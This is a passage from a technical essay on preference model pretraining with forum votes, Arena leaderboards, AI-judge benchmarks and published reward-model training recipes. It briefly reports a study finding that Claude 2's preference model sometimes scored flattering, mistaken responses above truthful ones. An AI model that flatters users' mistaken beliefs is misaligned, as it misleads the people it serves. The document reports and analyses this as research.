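The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The votes determine both β and the strengths, so the strengths compare models as if their responses had the same length and layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this correction, and the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone.

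Style control may overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. But it shows that style affects the votes, and a preference model trained on such votes would learn to favor the same styles. Anthropic did not correct its 2022 scores for style, so part of the measured improvement could have come from length and presentation.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. It found that some developers could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

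Every measured score is partly luck, so the highest of several is too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this error.

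The two sides differ widely on the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how different the researchers assumed the variants were, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. With 3,000 votes each, scores have a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average.

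The larger figures also include real differences between variants. LMArena regards these as legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the model that scores highest in the Arena may only be the one best suited to its voters. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both strong candidates on internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

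LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but not that of any adaptation to voters' tastes. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first replies for not addressing selective publication, which he considered the paper's most interesting point.

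Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. LMArena rejected a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the Arena's activity and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models that only have public weights (29.7%). The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the Arena's position depends on developers' trust.

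### The Arena in 2026

The Arena kept growing despite the criticism. By August 2026 its main text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report from the Iranian news agency Mehr News. The Arena uses a Bradley–Terry rating with style control, and developers still test unreleased models there under code names, according to its *FAQ*. Rivals have also appeared, such as Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which ranks models by human votes.

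ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking in the last week of November 2026 with 1527 points, while the model in tenth place had 1501. With that gap, people would prefer the leader only about 54% of the time. Third and tenth place were 11 points apart, the same as LMArena's own estimate of how much private testing could add to a score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth, one point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6, but first in the separate web development ranking.

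Voters may therefore be struggling to tell strong models apart on everyday requests, a return at a much higher level of the flattening that Askell and colleagues saw in 2021. The Arena has begun to add other measures. Its ranking of agents uses percentages instead of Elo-style scores, and in 2026 it introduced a measure of factual accuracy that checks the claims in a response.

### Benchmarks with AI judges

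Human votes take time to collect, so developers also use benchmarks scored by AI judges. In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, the judge grades or compares responses to a fixed set of prompts. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 prompts that resemble those in Chatbot Arena. Developers can rerun these tests on every new version of an assistant without recruiting human raters.

Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. The two score models in nearly the same way overall, but the figure doesn't measure how often the AI judge agrees with a person on individual comparisons. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so a judge can rank models well and still often differ from people on single responses.

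A high correlation also may not last once developers train for the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this experiment involved no human votes, so it doesn't show that the same training would raise a model's score in the Arena.

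Other studies found that AI judges share some of people's weaknesses. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that they penalized factual errors less than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Replacing people with an AI judge therefore saves money but does not stop raters from rewarding presentation over accuracy.

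### Did the industry leave Elo aside?

The use of Elo-style scoring to rank finished assistants spread further than almost anything else in Anthropic's two papers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that had adopted its platform. The platform has since become a business, LMArena, which began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback in September 2025. In January 2026, the company said that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026). UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reported annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

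Developers also use human comparisons before release, as Meta did with its 27 variants. LMArena says tests under code names help companies learn what to release. This resembles Anthropic's practice of having crowdworkers compare several versions of an assistant, except that an outside company now supplies the raters.

There is much less public evidence that developers routinely use new human Elo trials to audit a preference model during training. Such an audit compares the lead that the preference model predicts for each version of the assistant with the lead that people give it. In describing its service, the Arena mentions choosing between candidates and finding their strengths and weaknesses, but not this comparison. Developers could make it internally with the votes they buy, without publishing the results.

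If other developers seldom run such audits, the work involved is a more plausible reason than weak results, since Anthropic's audit found a large error in its preference model's predictions. An AI judge can compare every saved version of an assistant overnight, while people would need to make thousands of comparisons to detect a 10-point Elo difference between two of them. But an AI judge may share the preference model's bias toward length and formatting, and would then miss some of the errors the audit was designed to find.

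## What published training recipes report

Companies train preference models internally, so outsiders learn about them mainly from technical reports. Three details in those reports bear on PMP: which network the developer started from, how many preference pairs the model was trained on, and whether the data included forum votes.

### OpenAI's InstructGPT

In March 2022, three months after Anthropic proposed PMP, OpenAI described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to an appendix, OpenAI built the preference model by tuning a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on nine public datasets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, and then training it on human comparisons. Like PMP, this recipe added a stage before the human comparisons, but the added stage did not involve preferences. The main text gives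 a different starting point for the preference model, the supervised fine-tuned model.

OpenAI had kept the extra stage mostly for historical reasons, and it got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. None of these three starting points had learned from preference pairs, so the comparison didn't test preference model pretraining. Anthropic had similarly found that extra training on Reddit text had no effect without the preference loss. Still, a developer reading OpenAI's result in 2022 had some reason to think that a preference model's starting point didn't matter much.

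The figure usually given for InstructGPT's preference data, 33,000, is the number of prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which produces 6 to 36 pairs. The data therefore held between 198,000 and 1.19 million pairs, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

However, pairs from the same ranking overlap a good deal. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, and identifying one ranking takes about 18 yes-or-no answers. The 36 pairs therefore hold at most about half as much information as 36 separate judgements. By this estimate, OpenAI's rankings were equivalent to at most 150,000 to 610,000 separate comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted in a single pass because it trained on the same response up to eight times. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step.

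The finished model still had room to improve, even though it predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and two contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If the contractors all share one underlying preference and make independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement means that each follows the shared preference about 84% of the time, so a perfect preference model would score about 84%. Real contractors also differ in taste, which lowers this ceiling by an unknown amount.

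Bai and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's largest preference model had 6 billion parameters, but OpenAI had also tried models with 175 billion. The larger models could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and using them in reinforcement learning took far more computation, so OpenAI kept to the smaller size.

### Llama 2 and the million Stack Exchange pairs

Meta was unusually open about its preference data in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of chat models whose weights anyone can download. Its annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses and chose one. They made about 1.4 million such comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had collected a year earlier. Meta listed them alongside the public collections that it also used:

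| Source of pairs | Pairs | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's annotators | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 | 440 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 | 371 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 | 3.0 | 252 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 1.0 | 338 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 | 3.0 | 153 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 | 123 |
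| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 | 237 |

Stack Exchange accounts for 69% of the public pairs, almost exactly its share of Anthropic's PMP mixture. The Stanford set is made from Reddit votes, so Stack Exchange and Reddit together supply about 38% of all the pairs in the list. A major developer's preference data in 2023 therefore included both of the main forums that Anthropic had used.

Meta trained one preference model for helpfulness and another for safety, and mixed the public pairs with its own in both instead of training on the votes in a separate stage. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus "equal parts" of the remaining data, sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and the public sets. The report's wording can be read in several ways. Under any of them, Stack Exchange supplied somewhere between a sixth and a third of the helpfulness model's training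 data, if Meta sampled the public pairs in proportion to the size of each set. The safety model trained on far fewer votes, since 90% of its data came from Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

Meta first used the public pairs to train its early preference models while its annotators were still collecting comparisons, which is close to Anthropic's original reason for PMP. That reason no longer applied once Meta had more than a million comparisons of its own, but it kept the public pairs because it saw no sign that they made the model worse at judging Llama 2's responses. Its researchers thought the extra variety might help the preference model generalise and make it harder for the assistant to exploit. Meta's report gives no accuracy figures for a model trained without the public pairs, so it doesn't show whether they helped.

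Meta's result is still useful for judging the risk of mismatched rankings. Askell and colleagues had shown with artificial data that learning the wrong ranking first can be worse than learning none. Stack Exchange votes differ from Meta's comparisons because they concern single answers to technical questions rather than conversations of about four turns. Yet Meta noticed no harm, even though it trained on ranked pairs and did not use binarisation. (The report does say that Meta converted its data to a "binary ranking label format", but this only means that each pair has a chosen and a rejected response.) Meta's own comparisons may have prevented any harm by teaching the model throughout training where the two kinds of preference differ.

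Forum votes transferred badly without further fine-tuning. Meta tested SteamSHP-XL, a public preference model trained partly on the Stanford votes. It picked the better response in 75.7% of the Stanford pairs but only 52.8% of Meta's helpfulness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's own helpfulness model scored 80.0% and 63.2% on the same tests. Meta's pairs are a harsh test of forum votes because SteamSHP-XL had never trained on Meta's comparisons, whereas PMP always ends with fine-tuning on purpose-made ones. GPT-4, which had not trained on Meta's comparisons either, scored only 58.6% on them.

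Meta treated public data for supervised fine-tuning differently from public preference data. It set aside millions of public fine-tuning examples, wrote 27,540 of its own, and reported notably better results. The difference makes some sense, because an assistant copies the style and mistakes of the examples it imitates, while a preference model can still learn from comparing two mediocre forum answers.

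### Why a separate stage fitted badly

Meta started its preference models from checkpoints of the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a score. Meta did this to give both models the same knowledge. A preference model with less knowledge than the assistant can't detect some of the assistant's fabrications and may reward them.

Starting the preference model from the latest chat checkpoint removes one of PMP's attractions, that a single run per language model serves any number of preference tasks. Meta trained five successive versions of its assistant with RLHF. With this approach, a developer would have to repeat PMP for every new version or give up the knowledge shared between the preference model and the chat model. Mixing the votes with the other comparisons avoids this problem and requires neither a second loss nor GOOD and BAD labels. Meta's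 report does not mention PMP as an option, so this is only a plausible reason for preferring a mixture.

Meta changed its approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and built the preference model on the pretrained language model, the stage at which Anthropic would have inserted preference model pretraining (PMP). Meta trained it on all its preference data except pairs whose responses were too similar. For some prompts, annotators also improved the chosen response by editing it, which produced a ranking of three responses (edited, chosen, rejected) and so three pairs instead of one. The paper describes the data as Meta's own and doesn't give the total number of pairs.

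The Llama 3 report does record one technique that Meta dropped because its data had grown. Llama 2's annotators had marked how strongly they preferred a response, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, and Meta had built these answers into the loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good + m))

The margin m is larger when the preference is stronger, so the model has to separate the two scores further to get the same loss. With scores of 2.0 and 0.8, the ordinary loss is about 0.26, and a margin of 1 raises it to about 0.60. The margin made Llama 2's helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear winner. Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished as the data grew.

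According to the scale explanation, the same thing happened to PMP, but here a developer gives it as the reason for dropping the technique. The two techniques differ in that a margin gets more information out of each purpose-made pair, while PMP brings in information from elsewhere. Still, this case shows that a technique can work, appear in a prominent report and be absent from the same company's next major recipe without anyone having found a fault in it.

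### Large compilations and small collections

From 2024, developers without Meta's budget could also get preference data in bulk. *WorldPM* used three open collections to fine-tune its preference models. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons, and a collection from the RLHFlow project has about 800,000. UltraFeedback has four responses to each question, which *WorldPM* split into two pairs, giving about 100,000 comparisons. Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024) used about a million comparisons, according to Lambert. It defines a preference pair as two responses between which "some judge(s)" have chosen, which covers language models as well as people.

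*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, lists many preference models of that period with their starting networks and data. Most of those with open weights were adapted from someone else's language model, usually Llama 3 or Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The survey has one column for data and none for an intermediate stage. Its entries also don't always show whether a model learned from votes, because several models were trained on compilations, such as "Preference 700K", that could include forum votes alongside other pairs. For InternLM2, a Chinese family of models, the survey lists both the starting network and the data as unknown.

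Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does not fit the scale explanation well. It has 340 billion parameters, and the only data the survey lists for it is HelpSteer2. Anthropic's experiments suggest that PMP should help most when a very large model has only a few thousand comparisons, as here. Nvidia may have run other stages that the survey omits, or found that a few thousand careful judgements were enough for a model of that size. A modern language model has also seen far more text than Anthropic's had in 2021, including many discussions of what makes an answer good, and may need less help to learn what people prefer. If so, better language models reduced the need for PMP even where comparisons remained scarce. This explanation also involves scale, but in ordinary pretraining rather than in preference data, and it runs against Anthropic's finding that larger models gained more from PMP.

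Nvidia published more human comparisons, covering a range of tasks and languages, in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). It tested its preference models by using them to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further with reinforcement learning. The original model scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard, the benchmark with an AI judge. Training with an older Nvidia preference model raised the score to 80.7, a new one trained on English comparisons raised it to 87.0, and a multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The three runs used the same learning algorithm, but their scores differed by up to 17 points, so the choice of preference model mattered a great deal in 2025. Better preference models were still producing better assistants, at least by the standards of an AI judge, so a lack of such gains does not explain why developers lost interest in PMP.

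A few researchers kept preference model pretraining as a separate stage but didn't use forum votes to rank the answers. For *CodePMP*, a coding model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote the better answer in each pair and one with 1.3 billion wrote the worse. The pairs totalled 19 billion tokens, more than half the maximum possible size of Anthropic's PMP data. The researchers also checked that the better and worse answers had similar average lengths, which forum votes don't ensure, so that the preference model couldn't succeed merely by favouring long answers.

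### What Anthropic has disclosed since

After its April 2022 paper, Anthropic published shorter accounts of how it trains preference models, and they don't name PMP.

Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* described preference models fine-tuned from general language models to predict which of two responses crowdworkers would find less harmful. The training data came from roughly 10,000 conversations, most with one to four turns, so it probably contained a few tens of thousands of comparisons. That is much closer than the April paper's 162,000 to the range in which PMP had helped. The paper refers to Anthropic's two earlier papers, both of which include PMP, for details of the models and their training.

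There is better evidence for December 2022, when Anthropic was probably still pretraining preference models on forum votes (PMP), a year after it proposed the technique. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a language model uses a short list of written principles to judge which of two responses is less harmful. The team trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, "following the process in" the April paper. Taken literally, that process includes PMP. The paper also lists changes from the earlier training. The team had improved its language models and had stopped using context distillation before RLHF because it brought little benefit. The paper does not mention dropping PMP, which the team would probably have reported as well.

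The same reasoning is weaker for *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, October 2023). It reports preference models with 175 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the largest in the 2022 papers. It too refers to the April 2022 paper for the training process, but its glossary defines a preference model as a pretrained language model fine-tuned on comparisons, which is two stages rather than three. It is unclear whether the definition leaves out a stage or "pretrained" covers both kinds of pretraining.

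In the same month, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model used to train Claude 2, a commercial Anthropic product. The paper found that the preference model sometimes scored a response that flattered the user's mistaken belief above a truthful one. It describes the model's training data as a mix of human and AI judgements. Forum votes could have contributed to this preference, since voters may also reward answers they agree with, but readers can't check this from the description.

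Anthropic's product documents contain less detail. The *Model Card Claude 3* gives "unsupervised learning and Constitutional AI" as examples of the training methods, which implies that there were others. If Constitutional AI still followed the 2022 process, this could include PMP, but by then the name may have covered a very different procedure. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the pretraining data only as large and diverse. The system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models, cover training only briefly. Two of them give it less than a page, which is too little to describe how a company trains its preference models. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the introduction, the account of training data and process, and the section on crowdworkers all start on page 12. In the card for Claude Opus 5, the sections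 on training, crowdworkers and usage policy also start on a single page.

Public evidence indicates that Anthropic used preference model pretraining (PMP) until about the end of 2022, but doesn't show what it did afterward. Anthropic may have stopped using the technique, replaced the vote-based pairs with others, or kept it unchanged for years. The same uncertainty applies to every closed developer. Even a detailed recipe without PMP doesn't show whether the developer tried and rejected it or never considered it, because technical reports usually leave out most failed experiments.

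### Did preference data outgrow PMP?

In Anthropic's 2021 experiments, most of PMP's benefit appeared with fewer than about 10,000 comparisons. The next table compares that figure with those from recipes that disclose enough detail. "Pairs" means comparisons of assistants' responses, excluding pairs from public forums.

| Year | Preference model | Starting point | Pairs | Forum votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
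| 2022 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on public language tasks | 198,000 to 1.19 million, from 33,000 prompts | No |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Language model after PMP | 162,000 | Yes, in PMP |
| 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | Language model, probably after PMP | 318,000, of which 183,000 judged by AI | Probably, in PMP |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Chat model | 1.42 million | Yes, mixed with other pairs |
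| 2024 | Llama 3 | Pretrained language model | Not given | None mentioned |
| 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Nemotron-4 | About 7,000 | None listed |

PMP had helped most with fewer than 10,000 preference pairs. By the spring of 2022, within months of the proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least 16 times that many. Anthropic's 2021 forecast that datasets would be small was out of date almost at once for the companies best able to run PMP on a big model. This timing fits the scale explanation well, and it also means that leading developers never clearly needed PMP.

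Comparing only the number of pairs can exaggerate the difference, though. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 comes from narrow tasks, such as judging summaries. A chat assistant's preference model has to judge poems, code, and responses to medical questions and requests for help with a crime. If 1.4 million comparisons are spread over a few hundred kinds of request, each kind gets only several thousand, which is within the range where PMP helped. Consistent with this, the accuracy of Meta's preference models was still rising when it had used all its data, and its researchers expected more annotations to improve it further.

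It also matters what kind of benefit PMP provides. One possibility is that it saves a fixed number of comparisons, because the votes teach the model some general things that it would otherwise have to learn from crowdworkers. Say it saves 10,000. The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data can show roughly what this would be worth at different sizes. With natural logarithms, the gain in accuracy from having N extra comparisons on top of D is

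gain = 0.015 × log(1 + N / D)

Preference model pretraining (PMP) would then add about 1.6 percentage points with 5,000 purpose-made comparisons, 0.09 with 162,000, and 0.01 with Meta's 1.4 million, which is too small a gain to notice. If PMP works this way, it would not have been useful for training InstructGPT or Llama 2.

The other possibility is that PMP raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach, as Askell and colleagues said it often did, in which case the conclusion is reversed. Gaining one more point of accuracy still requires doubling the number of comparisons, which means 5,000 more for a team that has 5,000, but 1.4 million more for Meta. If PMP still added one point at Meta's scale, it would save more human work than it could have in 2021. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula is a rough guide this far outside the data it was fitted to. But the two possibilities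 lead to opposite advice for a company with a large dataset, and counting preference pairs cannot show which is correct.

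## Later experiments that trained preference models on forum votes

In *WorldPM*, published in May 2025, a team from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University tested whether preference model pretraining (PMP) still helps when a developer has hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Several smaller open projects had already used forum votes, but most used them as their final preference data rather than for pretraining before purpose-made comparisons.

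### Small open projects

Researchers at Stanford built the set of Reddit pairs that Meta later used for Llama 2. The full dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Unlike Anthropic's pairs, these account for the advantage of posting early, because a comment counts as better only if it came later and still has the higher score. Some distortion remains because Reddit displays the scores, and a high score attracts more upvotes.

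A language model with 3 billion parameters picked the better comment in 72% to 73% of these pairs. But a model trained on one subreddit did poorly on an unrelated one, such as when a model trained on cooking was tested on questions about cars. The Stanford researchers also suggested using only pairs in which the better comment had at least twice the other's score. On the cooking forum, a model trained on this smaller set, with at most five pairs per post, was more accurate than one trained on all the pairs, except on test pairs where one comment scored much higher than the other.

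Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, used the same timing rule to collect 1.37 million more Reddit pairs, but from communities they expected to disagree, such as political forums. Their preference models were right 63% to 66% of the time. Including each question's subreddit in the input raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. This gain shows that communities vote differently, but it removed very little of the error.

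In *StackLLaMa*, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) used only Stack Exchange data to turn Meta's Llama into a question-answering model. They fine-tuned it on the site's questions and answers, then ran reinforcement learning against a preference model trained on the site's votes. The preference model learned from 100,000 pairs, with another 50,000 held out for testing, according to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, which gives no accuracy figure. The guide recommends training on rankings because they work better in practice than good-or-bad labels. Anthropic had found that good-or-bad labels worked better for PMP, but the StackLLaMA team did not later train their preference model on other preferences, which could have conflicted with the forum's rankings.

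In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested StackLLaMA's preference model on pairs of machine-written answers. It picked the answer people had preferred 56.1% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time.

Rosset and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also trained small preference models of their own on 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. They put the size of the voters' preference into the loss:

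loss = max(0, λ − (r_good − r_bad)), with λ = log₁₀(votes for the better answer / votes for the worse)

If one answer has 30 votes and the other has 6, the margin λ is 0.70, so the loss is zero only when the model scores the better answer at least 0.70 higher. The researchers cite Anthropic for the logarithm, although Anthropic used it only to rank the answers.

The model trained on votes alone agreed with human judges on 38.3% of pairs, worse than guessing. The judges had compared the answers that GPT-4, ChatGPT and another chatbot, Vicuna, gave to 500 difficult questions. The researchers then added training pairs for other qualities, such as relevance, use of evidence and accuracy. Adding off-topic answers lowered agreement to 34.2%, but adding answers written by ChatGPT raised it to 56.5%, and the full set reached 66.8%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. The votes-only model probably failed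 because its training data contained no machine-written text, while all the answers in the test were machine-written.

Training on votes alone gave a poor result, but this is weak evidence about PMP, because the model had only 220 million parameters and was not trained on purpose-made comparisons.

By July 2023, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* offered more than a million pairs with votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, so a team that wanted to try preference model pretraining could download the votes instead of collecting them.

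### Choosing a forum

The Qwen team first compared three forums. It took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each set. None of these models was trained on purpose-made comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent on four tests, and its last row shows ArmoRM, an open preference model of similar size, for comparison.

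| Source of pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Right against wrong answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench test preference models on chat, reasoning and safety. Stack Exchange clearly provided the best training data of the forums tested. A model trained only on its votes predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's visitors better than the preference model ArmoRM did, while a model trained on Reddit votes did little better than guessing. Anthropic's Reddit data may have been better, because it came from only about 50 hand-picked subreddits.

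The most surprising result in the table is that the model learned as much about general preferences from votes on mathematical answers alone as from votes across all of Stack Exchange. Stanford had found poor transfer between unrelated subreddits, but it used an older and smaller model, and Stack Exchange's sites have stricter moderation and more similar standards than subreddits do.

How strongly voters preferred one answer mattered less than Stanford's advice suggests. *WorldPM* grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in score and trained a model on each group. The model trained on pairs that differed by only one or two points scored 79.9% on RewardBench, against 84% to 86% for the others, but it scored highest on RM-Bench. Predictions of Arena votes hardly differed between the models.

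The researchers had also expected forum votes to be noisy, so they had an existing preference model score each pair and dropped the pairs where it disagreed with the voters. This raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora votes from 69.0% to 85.4%, but that of the Stack Exchange model only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Models trained only on the discarded pairs got 16% to 20% right, so reversing all their choices would have given 80% to 84%.

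The researchers concluded from this that filtering mainly trains a new preference model to reproduce the old one's rankings, and that votes which look wrong may express real preferences. The experiment can't settle this, because any set of pairs selected because their labels contradict a good preference model's rankings will teach the opposite rankings, whether the voters were mistaken or wanted something different.

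### What more votes improved

For the main experiment, the team collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them for one pass. Anthropic had fewer than half as many pairs from the same site, although the total amount of text was similar, at about 30 billion tokens.

The researchers tracked the models' loss on three kinds of test while they were still learning from votes:

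- **Adversarial tests**, in which the worse response reads well but contains a planted factual error, drifts off the topic or leaves something out.
- **Objective tests**, in which one response is correct and the other is not, in subjects such as programming, mathematics and science.
- **Subjective tests**, which record the preferences of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4.

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law for all three models, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. On the objective tests, only the largest model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two of the six and got worse on some of the harder ones. The smallest model didn't improve on any. Anthropic had also found that PMP helped larger models more, but the size at which it begins to help evidently depends on the task.

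On the subjective tests, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. This is a drawback for the technique, since a preference model is meant to predict what people prefer.

The researchers also report a "moment of epiphany" in the largest model, when the training loss suddenly fell after about 12.6 million pairs. They suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but they observed the drop in a single run and did not examine what had changed inside the model.

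### Length and formatting

The team suspected that style was responsible for the subjective results. To check, it corrected for length, lists, headings and bold text, much as Chatbot Arena's style control does. The correction changed the results considerably on both Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements. The largest model now beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Arena votes, but still not on GPT-4's judgements. Even with the correction, more training on votes didn't improve either model.

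Style can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also did not fall with more votes on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines and correcting for style made almost no difference. The researchers leave the question open, but suspect that forum users and the people behind these tests also differ in what they want beyond style.

They also measured how strongly the model's choices depended on length, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether a response is the longer one and whether the model prefers it. For pairs in random order, phi equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer response, so phi is 0 if p is 50% and 0.2 if p is 60%. Forum voters somewhat favoured longer answers. The model at first favoured them much more than the voters did, but this excess shrank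 with more data and in larger models.

Early in training, the model was right in 82% of the pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose steadily on the second. The model had started by favoring longer answers, which was correct for most pairs, and needed millions of examples to learn when voters preferred the shorter one.

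The value of this depended on the test. The team had preference models from different points in training choose the best of 256 responses, and an AI judge graded the choices. The chosen responses became shorter as training went on. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to look for concise answers, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to look for the best output from a human perspective, the largest model did best after 600,000 pairs. A developer who tested PMP on AlpacaEval could easily have concluded that most of the votes were useless.

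### Does the benefit survive 800,000 comparisons?

The fine-tuning experiments in *WorldPM* are the best published test of the scale explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each language model, one already trained on votes and one not, on each of three open collections of purpose-made comparisons, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The paper reports accuracy on 18 tests of preference models and results on Arena-Hard, where the preference model chose the best of 64 responses by an assistant of its own size. The table shows the gain from PMP in points, with the 18 tests averaged.

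| Preference model and test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, average accuracy | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, Arena-Hard | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 72 billion parameters, average accuracy | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 72 billion parameters, Arena-Hard | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

PMP helped most with the smallest collection and least, or nearly least, with the largest, as expected under the scale explanation. For the larger model, the average gain in accuracy fell by about 90%. But PMP was still useful at 100,000 pairs, whereas in 2021 Anthropic had seen most of the benefit below 10,000.

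The larger model's assistant already won almost 90% of its comparisons, so the Arena-Hard figures understate how useful PMP was for that model. With 7,000 pairs, PMP removed about 10% of the larger assistant's remaining losses and 13% of the smaller one's. With 800,000 pairs, it removed 4% of the larger assistant's and 8% of the smaller one's.

These figures also help show whether PMP saves a fixed number of comparisons or raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach. For the larger model, a fixed saving fits all three averages well, with 15 million free votes having the same effect as about 400,000 purpose-made comparisons. By that estimate, Meta would have gained only about 0.2 points from PMP with the 1.4 million comparisons it had for Llama 2.

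Three averages are little data for fitting a curve, and the collections differ in content as well as size. A fixed saving in comparison data does not fit the smaller model's results, because its average gain did not shrink between 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. That model may have learned things from PMP that it could not learn from its comparisons.

Some gains in mathematics and programming were still substantial with 800,000 pairs. On one set of competition problems, PMP raised the larger model's accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%. On RM-Bench, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 76.6% to 80.4% in mathematics and from 65.4% to 67.8% in code, but the larger model's accuracy on the same RM-Bench mathematics questions fell from 87.8% to 86.2%.

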